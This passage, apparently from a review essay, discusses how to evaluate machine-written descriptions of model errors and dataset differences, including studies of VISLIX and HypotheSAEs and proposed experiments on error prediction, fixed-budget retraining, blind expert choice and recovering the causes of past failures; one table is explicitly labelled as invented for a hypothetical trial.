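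Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested *VISLIX*, a tool that explains an object detector's errors, with people who develop vision models professionally. VISLIX groups the errors. A language model then questions a vision-language model about each error and summarises what the errors in a group have in common. Six researchers and engineers who work on driver assistance and autonomous driving each used the tool for half an hour and rated whether its explanations were correct. They agreed with 65% of the explanations, were neutral about 21%, and disagreed with 14%.

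Two of the six experts said that the explanations could be superficial and miss the specific reason for an error. For example, one explanation said that a detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog. The researchers think it more likely that the towels and pillows hid part of the dog, which an engineer would fix differently. But the experts also discovered labelling errors, such as a car that the human labeller had missed and the detector had found.

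Nobody tested the explanations on new images, so the 65% measures how convincing they were. One expert did use VISLIX to test their own idea, that snow made cars harder to detect. The resulting group had a low precision (0.38) and recall (0.27), but it contained only eight missed cars, five false detections and, as those figures imply, three correct detections. VISLIX forms such a group from errors that match the search, then adds correct detections with similar embeddings. This can leave out cars that the detector found easily in snow, so its true precision and recall in snow may be higher.

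Ratings are also the main evidence about usefulness outside machine learning. In Xu and colleagues' study, scholars rated the descriptions that came only from the original HypotheSAEs method as moderately helpful at best. Movva and colleagues report that they used HypotheSAEs to find patterns in headlines and speeches that earlier detailed analyses had missed. This is evidence that the patterns are new, but we don't know whether other researchers have used them.

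### Few studies of people at work

Practitioners have the problem that these systems are meant to solve. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners and found that they often struggled with declining model performance after deployment, among other issues. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) interviewed five people who build applications such as banking chatbots about how their teams find, diagnose and fix failures. These studies can show what practitioners need, but they don't test whether a description of a dataset difference would help.

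Other studies come closer to testing whether descriptions help people. In *HiBug2* (2025), four practitioners used a system that finds error slices, compared it with its predecessor, and reported their preferences, including how useful the slices seemed for debugging. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) asked ten software developers and ten people in non-technical jobs to identify what had gone wrong when a coding agent failed, and why. This is a better measure than preference because the answers can be checked. But each explanation concerned a single failure instead of a pattern across a dataset.

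Very few recent studies involve practitioners, and none of them followed a team that received machine-written descriptions of its own data and acted on them. Researchers could test practical relevance more directly by measuring whether descriptions help people predict a model's errors or help a team improve a model on a fixed budget. They could also test whether experts facing a real decision choose the descriptions without knowing their source, and whether a system can recover the causes of past failures.

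### Predicting errors on new inputs

If a description identifies a real weakness, someone who has read it should be better at predicting when the model will fail. Researchers could show people new inputs, half of which the model gets wrong, and ask them to predict whether it gets each one right. If the inputs weren't balanced this way and the model was right on 90% of them, a person could also be right 90% of the time by always predicting success. One group would read the descriptions, another would look through a sample of errors, and a third would get neither.

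Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, used a similar measure for language models, testing whether people could anticipate the model's success or failure. An earlier study had taught people descriptions of the questions that GPT-3.5 tended to get wrong, but this hadn't made them more accurate when they answered questions with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues point out that accuracy may be the wrong measure, because a person can correctly decide not to trust the model on a mathematics problem and still be unable to solve it. They found that teaching did improve people's ability to anticipate the model's success or failure.

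They also define which patterns are worth teaching. Let *G* be the questions that fit a description, *W* the questions the model gets wrong, and *C* those it gets right. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|G \cap W|}{|W|}, \qquad \text{error ratio} = \frac{|G \cap W|}{|G \cap C|}$$

Coverage is the share of all errors that the description explains. If dataset A contains the errors, coverage is also the first term of the difference score. A description like "complex problem solving" may have high coverage but include so many correct answers that it is useless as a warning. The researchers therefore required an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning the model gets at least one in three such questions wrong. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five skills that met this threshold, covering 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, covering 11.2%. As models improve, there may be fewer broad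 patterns for people to learn.

Stringham and colleagues tested whether automatic methods could find these known patterns. In six of seven settings, giving GPT-4o all the errors and asking what they had in common scored higher than an adapted version of D5, which contrasts errors with correct answers. The score measures only how well the output covers the known patterns and doesn't penalize false ones. The contrast should prevent false patterns, so the result is weaker evidence against comparing datasets than it seems.

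One weakness of testing descriptions by prediction is that accurate predictions may not require descriptions. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) predicts which groups of tests a coding agent will do worse on after a change, by running a few tests from each group and examining the agent's logs. With a limited testing budget, it found the affected groups earlier than testing in random order did, without anyone reading a description. A fair test should therefore compare descriptions with a numerical predictor. A description can also predict errors without being informative, as "objects that are hard to see" probably would.

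The closest existing benchmark is HypoBench, which measures how well a language model labels new texts when given hypotheses. If the labels recorded whether another model had answered correctly, HypoBench would be nearly the same test, with a language model in place of the user.

### Improving a model on a fixed budget

Companies often respond to a known weakness by collecting more data. AdaVision tests a similar approach by fine-tuning ViT-H/14 on 600 images of failures from 30 topics, and separately on 600 ordinary images of the same objects. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

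| Test images | Before | 600 ordinary images | 600 AdaVision images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images on the 30 topics | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| The same topics, from Google image search | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| ImageNet | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |

The ordinary images account for more than half the gain on the 30 topics, so without them for comparison, AdaVision would appear about twice as useful as it was. However, the budget covered only the number of images, not the time people had spent finding failures.

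Yan and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the descriptions. They chose eight groups of errors made by a person detector and retrained it on extra copies of relevant training images. They selected these images either by similarity to the images in each group or by how well they matched VISLIX's description of the group. The detector's average precision was 0.754 before retraining, 0.788 after retraining on images selected by similarity and 0.785 on images selected by description. Further training on the original data lowered it to 0.727. On the eight groups, selecting by description gave slightly higher precision than selecting by similarity (an average of 0.57 compared with 0.54) and the same recall. The descriptions therefore worked about as well as image similarity, but it isn't clear that they added anything.

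Neither experiment gave the job to separate teams. In a hypothetical experiment that does, a detector finds 60% of pedestrians who wear work vests at night and 66% of wheelchair users, and does much better on everyone else. Three teams can each buy 1,000 labelled street images. One team receives ten descriptions of the detector's errors, another receives 100 randomly chosen errors, and the third receives nothing and buys ordinary street images. All three have the same number of hours and retrain the detector in the same way. Someone outside the teams has chosen the test groups in advance and kept them secret.

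| Invented results | Before | No guidance | Random errors | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work vests at night | 60% | 64% | 71% | 79% |
| Wheelchair users | 66% | 68% | 74% | 76% |
| Worst group | 60% | 64% | 71% | 76% |

The team with descriptions raises worst-group accuracy by 16 points. The team without guidance gains 4 points and the team with random errors gains 11, so the descriptions add only 5 points over looking at random errors. If none of the ten descriptions had mentioned wheelchair users, the first team might have bought no images of them and left accuracy on that group at 67%. Its worst-group accuracy would then be lower than the random-errors team's, even though it had fixed the problem with work vests.

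A gap of 5 points is also difficult to measure. With 200 test pedestrians in each group, its standard error is about 4.4 points. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 1,200 pedestrians per group, or somewhat fewer if the analysis accounts for all three detectors being tested on the same images. Teams also differ in skill, so a real trial would need several in each condition.

This test only rewards descriptions of errors that more data can fix. If a camera is out of focus, the best description would lead the team to repair it, and buying more images might achieve little. Because the groups are set in advance, a team also gets no credit for correcting a weakness that the organisers didn't know about.

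Waterbirds is the closest existing benchmark, because researchers already use it to compare repairs by worst-group accuracy. However, most of these repairs reuse or reweight the existing images, so nobody has to decide what to collect. The weak groups are also well known by now, so a language model could name them without seeing any errors.

### Choices by experts with a decision to make

Some people compare datasets for reasons other than repairing a model. For example, a hospital may want to know why patients on two wards describe their care differently, and a safety team may have to decide what to check before sending cars to another city. Researchers could test whether descriptions help with these tasks by asking the people responsible to choose between lists of descriptions without telling them where each list came from.

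For example, a safety team could receive one list from an automatic system and another from a colleague who spent a day looking through images from both cities. An editor would put both lists in the same style, since experts might otherwise recognise the machine's writing. The team would write down its plan before seeing the lists, then choose one list and revise the plan if needed. If the plan doesn't change, the descriptions probably made no difference, however highly the team rates them.

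A third list should come from a language model that was told the purpose of the comparison but saw no data. If experts choose this list as often as the system's, they are responding to plausible ideas rather than to anything found in the images. This could well happen, because the judge that rated entries for London's data catalogue gave slightly higher ratings to those from models that had seen only a dataset's title.

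The main weakness is that experts can choose badly. They may prefer descriptions that confirm what they already believe, or that fit a few memorable examples. Johnson and colleagues found that a good fit didn't predict correctness, which is a reason to worry about this. Researchers should therefore check that descriptions are valid before showing them to experts, and later find out whether the chosen ones led to good decisions. Real decisions are also hard to arrange and each one is different, so a study might include only a dozen.

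OpenD5 probably comes closest to testing whether descriptions help their users, since its comparisons come with goals and its raters didn't know which descriptions had used those goals. But the raters were the researchers who had written the goals, and they had no decision to make using the descriptions. In HypoArena, experts choose between answers in their own fields, but again no decision depends on their choice. The radiologists who helped build RadDiffBench selected clinically useful differences for the test, which is different from choosing among a system's outputs.

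### Recovering the causes of past failures

Investigators sometimes find out why a model failed only months or years later. Researchers could give a system the data available at the time of the failure and check whether the cause appears among its top descriptions. This test does not depend on anyone's opinion about usefulness, because finding the cause sooner would clearly have helped.

The 2022 system's rediscovery of the negative wording in MNLI was an informal version of this test. But GPT-3's training data may have included web discussions of that flaw. The test is fair only if the investigators' findings are newer than the model's training data. Each case therefore becomes unusable once newer models are trained on text about it, so organisers would need a steady supply of new failures.

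Some causes also lie outside the data. A system that compares only the images in ImageNet and ImageNetV2, for example, can't discover how people selected them. It might still describe a visible sign of the problem, such as objects that are harder to identify. The organisers would have to decide whether this deserves partial credit. They should also include cases where investigators found no meaningful change in the data, because otherwise a system could do well by always suggesting many causes.

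The investigated failures are also an unusual sample, because people tend to investigate serious failures and publish the causes they found. Subtle causes will therefore be rare in the test, so a high score wouldn't show that a system can find problems that human investigators miss.

HypoArena's accident and computer-failure cases would be suitable material, but its scoring would have to change. The error benchmark by Zhang and colleagues at Apple has more suitable scoring, because it measures how many of the experts' known slices a system recovers. However, the experts defined those slices by studying the same errors that the systems receive, so no later investigation confirmed them. Zhang and colleagues warn that a dataset may contain too few examples of some failures for statistical analysis to reveal them, and that automatically generated hypotheses may be incomplete.
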